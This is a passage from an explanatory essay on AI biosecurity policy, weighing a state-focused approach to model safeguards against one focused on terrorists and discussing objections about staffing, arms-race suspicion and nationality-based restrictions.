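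Anthropic's doubts are most convincing for vaccines, because a state with good scientists could choose or design an agent that existing vaccines don't stop. Masks and clean air are harder to defeat this way, because they don't depend on recognising a particular germ. None of these measures would do much against an assassination.

### The objections

The most obvious objection to a policy built around states is that it would leave people less protected against terrorists, because safety teams have limited staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and a similar push against state programs would also take people away from other work. Basic protections also seem to need attention still, since contractors used models without classifiers for eleven months.

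Many of the same measures help against both states and terrorists. Identity checks keep out amateurs, and securing model weights against theft by a government also helps against terrorism, because stolen weights could spread to a terrorist group. Developers would mainly have to choose between the two threats when deciding which tests to run and how much expert biology to block. It would be a mistake to weaken the existing filters against novices just because a government can get around them.

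The next objection is that suspicion could feed an arms race. If American officials treated every Chinese virology laboratory as a possible weapons site, China might respond by hiding more of its research, which would look even more suspicious. Unmonitored AI on classified American networks would raise similar suspicions in Beijing. If Cross and Carus and the American intelligence agencies are right, fear of a rival's program rarely starts new programs but helps keep old ones going. Openness about biodefence would reduce that fear more cheaply than anything else on this list.

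Finally, a state-centred policy can easily lead to judging people by nationality. The June export controls did this openly, and Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries does something similar, although most of the state-linked research Anthropic found was ordinary civilian science. Foreign citizens on temporary visas hold a large share of postdoctoral jobs in American laboratories, so a strict nationality rule would cut off many of the scientists who develop vaccines.

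Such a rule would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, an American with a security clearance, or the South African officials who ran Project Coast against their own citizens. What a laboratory does, who pays for it and whether it lets outsiders look at its work are better guides to its intentions than the nationality of its staff, although they take much longer to check.
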